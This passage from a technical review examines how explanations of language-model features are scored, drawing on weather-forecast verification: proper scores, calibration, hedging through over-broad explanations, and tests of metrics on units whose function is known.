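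McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area should depend on whether mistakes at the top of the ranking matter more than mistakes elsewhere, not on how rare positives are. In their simulations with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, choosing improvements by precision-recall area mostly helped the first group, and under one procedure it made the ranking within the second group worse. Pooling windows from many features into one precision-recall curve would carry the same risk, since improvements on features that fire often would tend to count for more.

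Both sides accept the arithmetic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) favors the ROC area because a measure of ranking is not meant to express the consequences of errors. That is fair, but false alarms do have consequences for someone reading a feature's label, which is a good reason to want precision for common features as well as rare ones. A tester who has measured recall and the false-alarm rate finely enough near the left edge of the ROC curve can calculate precision for any base rate, and so need not choose between the curves.

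### Scores for stated probabilities

The areas under ROC and precision-recall curves depend only on the order of the ratings. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models* gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates cancer risk. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

A *proper* scoring rule tests the stated probabilities themselves. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) calls a rule that assigns penalties proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. This property also discourages hedging.

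The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability x and the outcome y, which is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if not. If the true probability is q, the expected score for stating x is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². Its derivative with respect to x is 2(x − q), so the expected score is lowest only at x = q, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

To see where a Brier score comes from, group the windows by stated probability. Let group k have nₖ of the n windows, a stated probability xₖ and an observed share of firings oₖ. Then

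Brier score = Σ nₖ(xₖ − oₖ)² / n − Σ nₖ(oₖ − p)² / n + p(1 − p)

The first term, *reliability*, measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened, so lower is better despite the name. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the scorer separates windows with different chances of firing. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate.

For p = 0.001, uncertainty is 0.000999, which is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always states 0.001. Always stating zero scores 0.001, only 0.1% worse. All Brier scores for a rare feature look excellent, so testers compare them with that constant forecast:

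Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / p(1 − p)

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score can be improper even when the scoring rule it is based on is proper. This can happen when the score's denominator depends on the outcomes in the test. Using a fixed denominator of p(1 − p), with p measured beforehand on a large corpus, avoids the problem.

Suppose the scorer states 0.95 whenever it would have said "yes" and zero otherwise. The table gives the results for A and B, first with these probabilities and then with the observed shares in their place. The observed shares are 0.75 for "yes" and 0.0004 otherwise with A, and 0.045 and 0.00005 with B. All columns except the last are multiplied by 1,000.

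| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stating 0.95 or 0 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| B, stating 0.95 or 0 | 17.13 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 18.08 | −17.1 |
| A, calibrated | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B, calibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With B and overconfident probabilities, the scorer does about 18 times worse than it would by always stating the base rate. Calibration corrects this but leaves the scorer with only a little skill, because a window that B covers still has less than a 5% chance of being a firing.

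The logarithmic score is −log of the probability stated for what actually happened, averaged over the windows. It is also strictly proper. With natural logarithms, always stating 0.001 gives a score of 6.9 on each firing window and 0.001 on each silent one, for an average of 0.0079. Stating zero for a window on which the feature fires makes the average infinite, even if it happens only once in a million windows. A and B both get infinite averages this way in the first two rows of the table.

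Testers usually avoid infinities by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, but the result then depends on the floor. Suppose the scorer states 0.75 for the windows it selects with A and the floor for all the others, including the 400 missed firings. Its skill relative to the base-rate forecast is 0.24 with a floor of one in a million and −0.45 with a floor of one in a trillion. Software can also create false zeros, because interfaces to language models often return probabilities for only the likeliest tokens. When Chen read the probabilities of the answers 0 to 10 from a Llama model with a limit of 20 tokens, 21 of 100 trial sequences had at least one position with no usable digit. With a limit of 100 tokens, 88 of 11,590 sequences still failed. Chen dropped the failures rather than filling them with zeros.

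The two proper scores also differ on how much better A is than B. With calibrated probabilities, A has a logarithmic skill of 0.50 and B has 0.44, while their Brier skills are 0.45 and 0.04. B gains on the logarithmic score from what it rules out, since a window outside B has only one chance in 20,000 of being a firing. With A, each of the 400 missed firings adds a penalty of 7.8. A tester who mainly wants to penalize over-broad explanations should therefore prefer the Brier score.

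### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of firings in each group against the stated probability. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. Points below the diagonal mean that the scorer overstates the chance of firing. Calibration alone is not enough, because a scorer that always states 0.001 for a feature that fires at that rate also produces a single point on the diagonal. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

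For a rare feature, the upper end of the diagram is based on very few windows. A calibrated scorer cannot state high probabilities often, because its probabilities have to add up to about the number of firings. In 10,000 natural windows with ten firings, A would select about eight windows, of which six should be firings. With six firings in eight windows, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 35% to 97%. In a million windows, the top group has 800 windows, and the standard error of its observed firing rate is 1.5 percentage points.

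Nearly all the other windows fall in the bottom left corner. On linear axes, stated probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 are almost the same point, but across 999,000 silent windows, 0.01 implies ten times as many firings as 0.001. Logarithmic axes make an error of this size visible.

### Calibration for extremes

The methods so far treat firing as yes or no. If a scorer instead states a probability for each level of activation, the tester may want to know whether those probabilities are right for the strongest firings. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that ordinary proper scores are of little help with this. Earlier work had shown that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with the wrong behaviour at the extremes, and they prove that using a whole class of such rules does not solve the problem.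 If a forecast is wrong only above some very high level, the error barely changes the average score because values that high are so unlikely.

Allen and colleagues propose two checks at a high threshold t. For occurrence, they divide the share of outcomes above t by the average probability the forecasts gave to exceeding t. This ratio should approach 1 as t rises. For severity, they take only the cases above t and test whether the forecasts were right about how far above t the outcomes went. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of extremes on average but put them in the wrong cases, and will then underestimate their severity. They demonstrate the checks on forecasts of European rainfall.

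The occurrence check is easy to apply to features. With B and a stated 0.95, the scorer's probabilities add up to about 19,900 firings per million windows, but only 1,000 occur, so the ratio of actual to predicted firings is 0.05. A scorer that always stated the base rate would pass, so this check is not enough on its own. The severity check is harder to apply. The theory assumes continuous forecasts and outcomes that almost never equal their upper limit, while a simulation scale of 0 to 10 puts all the strongest activations at 10. A tester could compare results at a few fixed thresholds, but the limit itself would mean little on such a scale.

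### From a balanced test to natural text

Probabilities that are calibrated on a balanced test set are far too high for natural text. As with precision, a change in the share of firings multiplies the odds by a constant factor. If firings make up a share π of the test set,

natural odds = test odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In a balanced set, the prior odds of a positive, p/(1 − p), are 1. A probability of 0.95 on that set means odds of 19 to 1. When only one case in 1,000 is positive (p = 0.001), the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9%.

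| Calibrated probability on a balanced set | Probability in natural text, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

The entire useful range of ratings lies above 0.99, where a small test can barely distinguish one rating from another. If 0.99 is the correct rating for a group of 100 windows, the feature will be silent in one of them on average. But 37% of the time it will be silent in none, and the tester could not then tell 0.99 from 0.999, even though the two ratings imply precisions of 9% and 50%.

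The correction also assumes that the scorer's probabilities fit the mix of firing and non-firing passages in the test set, and it is unclear what mix a language model's probabilities reflect. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to select which of eight contexts should activate the feature, without telling it that four do. In the prompts of Paulo and colleagues, the printed detection example has two firing passages out of five, and the fuzzing example has three correct items out of five. Such examples suggest that firings are common, but the model's answers may still depend on a prior estimate of how often the concept occurs. It is safer to measure calibration on the test set and correct the ratings to match before converting them to the mix in natural text. This calculation has to exclude hard negatives unless the tester weights them by their natural share.

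No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated language-model scorers are on this task. Chen obtained graded answers from the digit probabilities described above and from Jev, a commercial model that returns a distribution over fixed answer options. Chen scored the average level from each by correlation, which cannot be used to tell whether the underlying probabilities were calibrated.

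### Correlation as a score

The usual simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations â and the real ones a, over all tokens together:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(â − mean â)²]

Adding a constant to every prediction shifts the mean of â by the same amount, so the differences from the mean stay the same. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Neither change affects the correlation. As Chen notes, OpenAI's original procedure calibrates the simulated activations by fitting a straight line, so it leaves the score unchanged whenever the line slopes upwards. Nonlinear changes do affect the correlation, though only a little in Chen's example, where the real activations are 0, 1 and 2, the predictions are their squares, and r falls from 1 to 0.96.

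Suppose a feature fires on one of ten tokens, and four scorers each pick two tokens, including the right one. The scorers differ only in the probabilities they state.

| Stated for the two tokens | Stated for the other eight | Correlation | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.100 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.091 | 0.30 |
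| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.282 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | undefined | 0.090 | 0.33 |

Only the first scorer is calibrated, and only it beats the constant base-rate forecast in the last row on the Brier score. The probabilities from the scorer in the fourth row imply that the feature fires on more than half of all tokens, and the correlation does not penalize this.

A score can reasonably ignore the scale of activations, because it differs for every feature and no explanation mentions it. It would be unfair to penalize a simulator for predicting 7 where the feature's value was 31. But zero is not arbitrary, because it separates inactive from active, so a score that ignores shifts also ignores whether the simulator predicts that the feature is usually inactive.

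For yes/no outcomes, the square of the correlation equals the Brier skill score that the scorer would have after the best straight-line correction to the level and scale of its scores. In the example this is 0.67², or 0.44, which is the first scorer's skill.

The correlation still depends on the mix of text. If the scorer answers only yes or no, the correlation between its answers and the feature's firing is 0.67 with A and 0.21 with B over a million natural windows, but 0.65 and 0.93 on a balanced test set. Correlation on natural text therefore penalizes an over-broad explanation, though it cannot detect a wrong level. Simulation tests usually add many of the feature's strongest firings, which weakens this penalty.

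## Hedging: raising a score without predicting better

Simulation tests that add many of a feature's strongest firings encourage explanation writers to describe too much text. Similarly, a forecaster who knows how a score works can often raise it without knowing any more about the weather. Meteorologists call this hedging and have worked out which scores allow it.

### What counts as hedging

In meteorology, a forecaster hedges by issuing a forecast that differs from his or her judgement. In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe quotes Murphy and Epstein, who wrote in 1967 that forecasters should state their true beliefs, but also that a forecaster graded by a particular score "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" to do well on it. Both statements are reasonable, but they conflict unless hedging cannot improve the score.

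This definition suits probabilities better than yes/no forecasts. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a tornado can say only "yes" or "no", and neither matches his belief. Ferro and Stephenson conclude that every yes/no forecast is hedged in this sense, so the definition cannot separate good scores from bad ones.

Murphy and Daan offered another approach in 1985. Suppose an employer tells forecasters to say "tornado" whenever one is more likely than not. A score is *consistent* with this directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. If the score is not consistent, forecasters can gain by ignoring the directive, which is also hedging.

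Stephenson tested a cruder kind of hedging, in which the forecaster changes answers at random. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes when there were 51. If he had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only on heads, he would have had about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but his Peirce score would have halved, from 0.523 to 0.261. Randomly dropping a share α of the "yes" forecasts multiplies recall, the false-alarm rate, and therefore their difference, the Peirce score, by 1 − α. Randomly changing a share of the "no" forecasts to "yes" also shrinks the difference, so random switching never raises a positive Peirce score.

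Jolliffe asks whether switching forecasts at random is the only way to depart from one's beliefs. A writer of explanations can plainly also do so by widening an explanation from "*stop* after *don't*" to "*stop*". The added text resembles the text on which the feature fires, and the feature will fire on some of it. In *The impenetrable hedge* (2008), Jolliffe writes that none of the properties meant to prevent hedging "is fully understood".

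### The chance at which "yes" pays

A forecaster has to decide how high a probability must be before saying "yes". Suppose a feature fires on some window with probability q. Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" turns a miss into a hit with probability q, and a correct rejection into a false alarm with probability 1 − q.

For accuracy, the two changes count equally, so "yes" pays when q is above one half. For the Peirce score, a hit adds 1/(pn) and a false alarm subtracts 1/[(1 − p)n], so "yes" pays when

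q / p > (1 − q) / (1 − p), which simplifies to q > p

Balanced accuracy has the same threshold. For a feature that fires on one window in a thousand, a scorer raises its expected score by saying "yes" whenever the chance of firing is above 0.1%.

F1 is 2a / [(a + b) + (a + c)]. An extra "yes" adds one to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, where q is the window's chance of firing. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so F1 rises when 2q > F1. The scorer should therefore keep answering "yes" to more windows until their chance of firing falls to half the best F1 it can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this rule for calibrated probabilities. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold is never above one half.

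EDS ignores false alarms, so any chance of a hit is worth taking and its threshold is zero. A similar calculation for EDI gives a threshold that depends on the current table. The odds q / (1 − q) must exceed (log H / log F) × a / b.

The table applies these rules to explanations A and B from the worked example, with p = 0.001. It shows how likely the feature must be to fire in an extra window for covering that window to raise the score.

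| Score | Starting from A (narrow) | Starting from B (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 33% | 4.3% |
| EDI, not frequency-matched | 15% | 0.06% |
| Peirce, balanced accuracy | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| EDS | 0 | 0 |

The worse an explanation is, the more easily extra "yes" predictions raise its F1 and EDI. At B, predicting "yes" even on windows where the feature fires less often than average would raise EDI. Frequency matching removes this incentive because it fixes the number of predicted firings, so each extra "yes" has to replace another.

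Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier has no information, so that every item has the same probability of being positive, it maximizes F1 by labeling every item positive. In their example, medical articles are tagged with 26,853 subject labels. If a classifier loses the information that predicts rare labels, maximizing the average F1 over labels can mean assigning those labels frequently. An explainer is in the same position when no short text can predict a feature. The most general explanation would get the best F1, even if that score is only 0.002.

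All these figures are for natural text. On a balanced test set, the threshold for both the Peirce score and plain accuracy is 50%, which corresponds to 0.1% in natural text. If the best attainable F1 on the set is 0.96, the F1 threshold is 48%, which corresponds to 0.09%. Balancing the test set therefore removes the protection that accuracy and F1 would otherwise give against over-broad explanations.

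### Proper scores and ROC areas

Proper scores prevent a forecaster from gaining by misstating a probability. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), Jolliffe and Stephenson compare them with a score that lacks this property, the average absolute difference between the stated probability x and the outcome. If the forecaster believes q, the expected penalty is

(1 − q)x + q(1 − x) = q + x(1 − 2q)

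When q is below one half, the expected penalty is lowest at x = 0. A scorer whose estimate of the chance of a firing is 40% therefore does best by stating zero. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −(1 − q) log(1 − x) − q log x, and its derivative is (1 − q)/(1 − x) − q/x. The derivative is zero only at x = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the scorer states its actual estimate, as with the Brier score.

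Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a score averaged over separate forecasts can't be both proper and equitable. Under a strictly proper score, the best constant forecast is the base rate, but an equitable score must give all constant forecasts the same result. They consider propriety more important for probability forecasts.

Propriety governs the probabilities the scorer states after reading an explanation, but not which windows the explanation covers. If a calibrated scorer gives every covered window the same probability, its Brier skill for a rare feature is almost exactly precision times recall, or 0.45 for A and 0.04 for B. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) shows that a measure proportional to this product is highest when the threshold is set where the chance of a positive is half the precision. Widening A would raise the score only if the added windows fired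 more than about 38% of the time. That is a strict requirement, but B could still gain by adding windows that fire 2.3% of the time.

An explanation can avoid this trade-off by separating likely cases from unlikely ones. Given "usually *stop* after *don't*, rarely *stop* elsewhere", a calibrated scorer can assign a high probability to the first group and a low one to the second. A proper score gives credit for that distinction, which a yes/no test discards.

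The area under a ROC curve resists hedging for another reason. The curve includes every threshold, so a forecaster has none to choose, and saying "yes" more readily doesn't change the order of the ratings. But a new explanation does change the order. With a yes/no scorer, the ROC area equals balanced accuracy, and broadening the explanation raises it whenever the feature fires in the added windows more often than its base rate.

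### Hedging in words

The best-known example of an over-broad explanation comes from the "don't stop" neuron and is older than the sparse autoencoders that now supply most features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering the neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues and EleutherAI later used the example.

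To see how much the wider explanation gains, suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million windows, 700 with "don't stop" and 300 with "won't stop". Another 9,000 windows contain "stop" in other contexts, and the feature doesn't fire on them.

| Explanation | Windows covered | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 700 | 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.82 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
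| "stop" | 10,000 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| stopping or ending | 40,000 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.05 |

Of the windows where "stop" appears outside "don't stop", 3.2% are firings. That is far above the 0.1% needed for covering them to raise balanced accuracy, and far below the 41% needed to raise F1. An explanation that included every firing could cover 30% of all text and still tie with the narrow one on balanced accuracy.

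The correct explanation scores highest on both metrics, but an explainer can seldom identify it with certainty. Suppose the explainer has seen only passages with "don't stop", and assigns a 90% probability to the feature firing only on that phrase and 10% to it firing on "won't stop" as well. The explanation "don't stop" then has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.985, while "stop" gets about 0.995 in either case. The narrower explanation has the higher expected score only if the explainer assigns it a probability above about 97%. This is hedging in the original sense, because the explanation with the best expected score is not the one the explainer rates most likely. Under F1, "don't stop" would have an expected score of 0.98 and "stop" less than 0.2.

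The simplest way to hedge is to name a wider category. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on pictures of pets. The label "animal" gets perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" each get perfect precision. Neuronpedia has two labels for one feature of GPT-2, written by different models: "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts" and "phrases related to stopping or cessation". The second covers much more text, but a test with few passages where the feature doesn't fire would seldom penalize it for that.

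A writer can also join alternatives with "or". Under balanced accuracy, each new alternative raises the score if the feature fires on the added text more often than the base rate. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to discourage this by instructing a judging model to accept a comma-separated list only if its items describe one unified property, and to be conservative about vague words such as "things", "terms" and "important words". These instructions address an explanation's wording rather than its false alarms. "The word *stop*" is short and specific, so it could pass unless the judge compared it closely with the marked passages. An accurate list for a feature that fires on two unrelated things would get a low mark.

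Vague wording can make one explanation fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a discrimination score for such cases. It measures how well a judge can use an explanation to tell the feature's texts from those of its neighbours, which are other features that tend to fire on the same text. "Plural nouns" scores about 0.5, no better than guessing, against another feature that also fires on plural nouns. With eight neighbours and four texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. It penalises an explanation for covering too much text only where a neighbour fires on the excess. For example, it does not penalise the explanation "stop" if no neighbour fires on the other uses of the word.

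### Choosing among candidate explanations

A hedged explanation can be selected even if nobody meant to hedge. If a tester generates many explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice will favour whatever the score doesn't penalise.

A test on 50 firing passages and 50 random silent ones often fails to separate the correct explanation in the table from the over-broad "stop". In 64% of such tests, a careful scorer using "stop" raises no false alarms, so the two explanations tie. If the scorer also misses one firing in twenty when using the longer, correct explanation, "stop" scores higher in 83% of tests. Retesting the winner on new passages would correct for luck in the first test, but "stop" would usually win again because it would raise just as few false alarms in the new test.

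Methods that revise explanations based on their scores are common. EleutherAI suggested showing an explainer its earlier attempts and their scores so that it could improve on them. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts with broad explanations drawn from high-activation passages, then refines them. When OpenAI announced its 2023 work on neurons, it reported higher scores after GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanations in light of the neuron's activations. That procedure at least looks for false alarms. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* does so more directly, by searching for sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do, because explanations "tend to be overly broad".

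Selection can also favour explanations that are too narrow. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer with feedback from activations, and tests explanations by generating texts from them and measuring whether the feature fires. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about web development instructions, and texts written to fit it produced no activation. For another, the label was "third-person singular verbs", while the trained explainer identified the word "Hates" in film titles. Two texts written from that explanation activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence against the old label, but it doesn't show what else the feature fires on. The test doesn't count misses, where the feature fires on text the explanation doesn't cover, so a method that kept explanations by this test alone would favour narrow ones.

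### The forecaster's dilemma

The public tends to start judging forecasters after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the L'Aquila earthquake, which struck without a public warning and killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that when people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

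Their demonstration uses a quantity Y that is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and random noise, with variance 2/3. The best forecaster knows μ and forecasts it. An "extremist" also knows μ but forecasts μ + 2.5. A third forecaster knows nothing and always forecasts zero. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error over all 10,000 cases and over the 5% with the highest outcomes.

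| Forecast | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's overall error is ten times that of the best forecaster, but it scores better on the extreme cases. An outcome is usually extreme because both the predictable part and the noise were large. On average μ accounts for only a third of Y, so even the best possible forecast looks far too low when only the highest outcomes are scored.

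Testing an explanation only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly creates the same incentive. "Fires on all text" gets every item right because the test has no passages where the feature is inactive. Most tests also include some random passages, which stop "fires on all text" from scoring well, but "stop" can still do so easily. The problem is therefore milder than in the earthquake case, though it has the same cause.

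Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For an explanation, this means collecting passages it covers and checking how often the feature fires on them, which measures precision. Huang and colleagues took a similar approach, using sentences written to fit each explanation.

This advice is in tension with Ebert and Milne's argument that a measure of skill should take the outcomes as fixed. They could correctly reply that the Peirce score uses both events and non-events, whereas the dilemma arises from discarding the non-events. But the Peirce score still rewards overprediction when a feature is rare.

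### Whose costs set the threshold

A low threshold is not always a mistake. In the cost-loss model, which Stephenson (2025) uses in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, a person can pay C for protection or risk a larger loss L if the event occurs. Without protection, the expected loss is qL, so it pays to act when q is above C/L. Someone who acts on every "yes" forecast has an average cost per case of

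pL − p(L − C)H + (1 − p)CF

This is lower than the cost of never acting only if

H / F > [C / (L − C)] × [(1 − p) / p]

which is the same as requiring precision to exceed C/L. If a loss is ten times the cost of protection and p = 0.001, H/F must exceed 111. It is 3,000 for A and 47.5 for B, so a user with these costs should act on A but ignore B.

Every score implies such a user. Accuracy suits a user whose loss is twice the cost of acting, while balanced accuracy in natural text suits one whose loss is 1,000 times the cost. Explanation B leads to a lower total expense than A when the loss is more than about 58 times the cost. A user's attitude to risk can also lower the threshold. In Stephenson's example of a hazard with a 1-in-30 chance each day, a false-alarm rate of 0.08 minimizes the average monthly loss, but a rate of 0.23 best limits unusually large monthly losses.

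Misses matter more to a researcher who wants to find the passages in a huge archive on which an "online scams" feature fires. Running the model on the whole archive would take too much compute, so the researcher runs it only on text that fits the explanation. A false alarm wastes one run, while a miss loses a passage for good. If finding a passage is worth 1,000 runs, the total penalty over a million windows is about 401,000 runs with A and 71,000 with B, so B, the broad explanation, is much better for this search.

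False alarms matter more to a developer who uses the label "stop" to decide where switching the feature off will correct a model's behaviour. Suppose each intervention is half as bad as leaving a real case uncorrected. In the invented example, doing nothing leaves 1,000 cases uncorrected. With "*stop* after *don't*", the developer intervenes 700 times and misses 300 cases, which is as bad as leaving 650 cases uncorrected. With "stop", the developer intervenes 10,000 times, nine times in ten on text where the feature was already inactive. This is as bad as leaving 5,000 cases uncorrected, or five times as bad as having no label.

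## Experiments on units whose function is known

The "stop" example uses invented counts, but researchers can also test scores on real networks, using units whose function they already know. A unit is any part of a network that produces one number per input, such as a neuron, a sparse feature, or an image classifier's output for "golden retriever". When researchers know the correct explanation of a unit, they can make that explanation worse on purpose and check whether its score falls.

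### Deleting and doubling the labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues did this for 18 scores. They treat every score as a comparison of two lists. The first list gives the unit's activation on each item in a dataset. The second records whether the concept named in the explanation is present in each item, and it replaces the scorer's predictions.

The *missing-labels test* makes the explanation too specific by changing each "present" label to "absent" with probability one half. The *extra-labels test* makes it too general by randomly marking other items "present" until there are about twice as many "present" labels. For a perfect explanation, the first change halves recall and leaves precision at 1, while the second halves precision and leaves recall at 1. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a score detects a change if it falls by more than 0.001. A score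 passes if it detects both changes for over 90% of units, both in experiments and in simulations of ideal units.

The experiments covered eight settings. Four used output units or hidden neurons from three image classifiers, two used sets of 112 units that detect attributes of birds, and two used the outputs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The table gives the average share of units for which each score detected the change.

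| Score | Too specific | Too general | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Precision-recall area | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | misses general |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | misses general |
| ROC area | 95.0% | 59.2% | misses general |
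| Correlation, half the items top-activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | misses general |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | misses specific |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | misses specific |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails both |

Recall can never fall when labels are added, so it cannot detect explanations that are too general. The most common human test, in which people judge whether an explanation fits a unit's strongest inputs, has the same serious fault because it measures only recall. Precision does not detect explanations that are too narrow. Deleting labels at random leaves the same share of the remaining labels correct on average, so precision rises about as often as it falls. Accuracy and rank correlation depend mostly on the many items where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

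Two other scores had mixed results. A weighted form of mutual information passed only with some parameter choices. The area under the precision-recall curve, computed with the roles of unit and concept swapped, failed only in simulations where the unit fired half the time.

F1's average also hides a poor result on the 365 output units of a scene classifier, where F1 detected only 56.8% of over-specific explanations. The likely cause is the threshold for counting a unit as firing. F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of firings and labels, so when very few items count as firings and many have the label, it is nearly proportional to precision and shares precision's weakness with over-specific explanations. Even a score that passes therefore needs a sensible firing threshold.

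### Failures grow as units fire more rarely

The simulations used ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present. This table shows how far each score fell when the labels doubled.

| Score | Fires on 50% of items | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Correlation | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
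| Balanced accuracy | 0.498 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | <0.0001 |
| Correlation, half top-activating | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | <0.0001 |

When a unit fires on half the items, every score in the table falls sharply. When it fires on 0.1% of them, balanced accuracy barely changes because the false-alarm rate shrinks with the base rate, but F1 and correlation still fall enough to be useful.

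The experiments show the same pattern. Balanced accuracy detected every over-general explanation of the bird attributes, each of which is present in at least 5% of images, but it detected fewer than 10% of the over-general explanations for the two GPT-2 models. The overall detection rate of 54% averages over common and rare concepts, so it overstates the rate for a sparse feature that fires on one window in a thousand.

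Balanced accuracy usually moves in the right direction. On the ImageNet output units, it detected 23% of over-general explanations with the standard threshold of 0.001 and 99.8% with a threshold of 0.0001. However, these experiments had exact labels for the whole dataset, and a test with 50 passages of each kind could not measure such a small drop. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition that avoids the arbitrary threshold. Under this definition, a metric passes if its score drops by at least some fixed amount, however rarely the unit fires. F1 passes with any minimum drop below one third, but balanced accuracy fails because its drop shrinks to zero as the unit fires more rarely.

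The result for correlation applies directly to the usual simulation tests of language-model explanations. With items drawn evenly from the dataset, correlation detected 99.9% of over-general explanations. When 25 of 50 items came from the unit's top 0.2% of activations and the other 25 were random, the figure fell to 60%. The extra labels can only show up among the random items. For an ideal unit with base rate p, the chance that at least one of them has an extra label is

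1 − (1 − p)²⁵

This is 93% for p = 0.1 but only 2.5% for p = 0.001. In simulations, it was 92.8% and 2.7%. In the experiments, detection was between 45% and 51% in six of the eight settings, about the same as a coin toss, and above 93% for the bird attributes.

Oversampling strong activations is harmless if the tester corrects for it with importance weights. In their later work on crowdsourced ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the correlation over the whole dataset by applying the weights to the mean, the standard deviation, and the products that make up the correlation.

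### Ranking correct explanations above wrong ones

The second experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* pairs every unit with every concept in a list and scores all the pairs. A good metric scores the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. The paper measures this with the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

The paper gives the number of settings inconsistently, as ten, eight and four. Its appendix lists ten, and averaging over those reproduces the published results. The table shows these averages and the results for three of the individual settings.

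| Score | Average of ten | ImageNet classes | Classes and broader categories | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| ROC area | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
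| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Correlation, half top-activating | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Correlation ranks first on average, probably because it uses the strength of each activation, which F1 discards. It is also hard to find one firing threshold that suits every unit.

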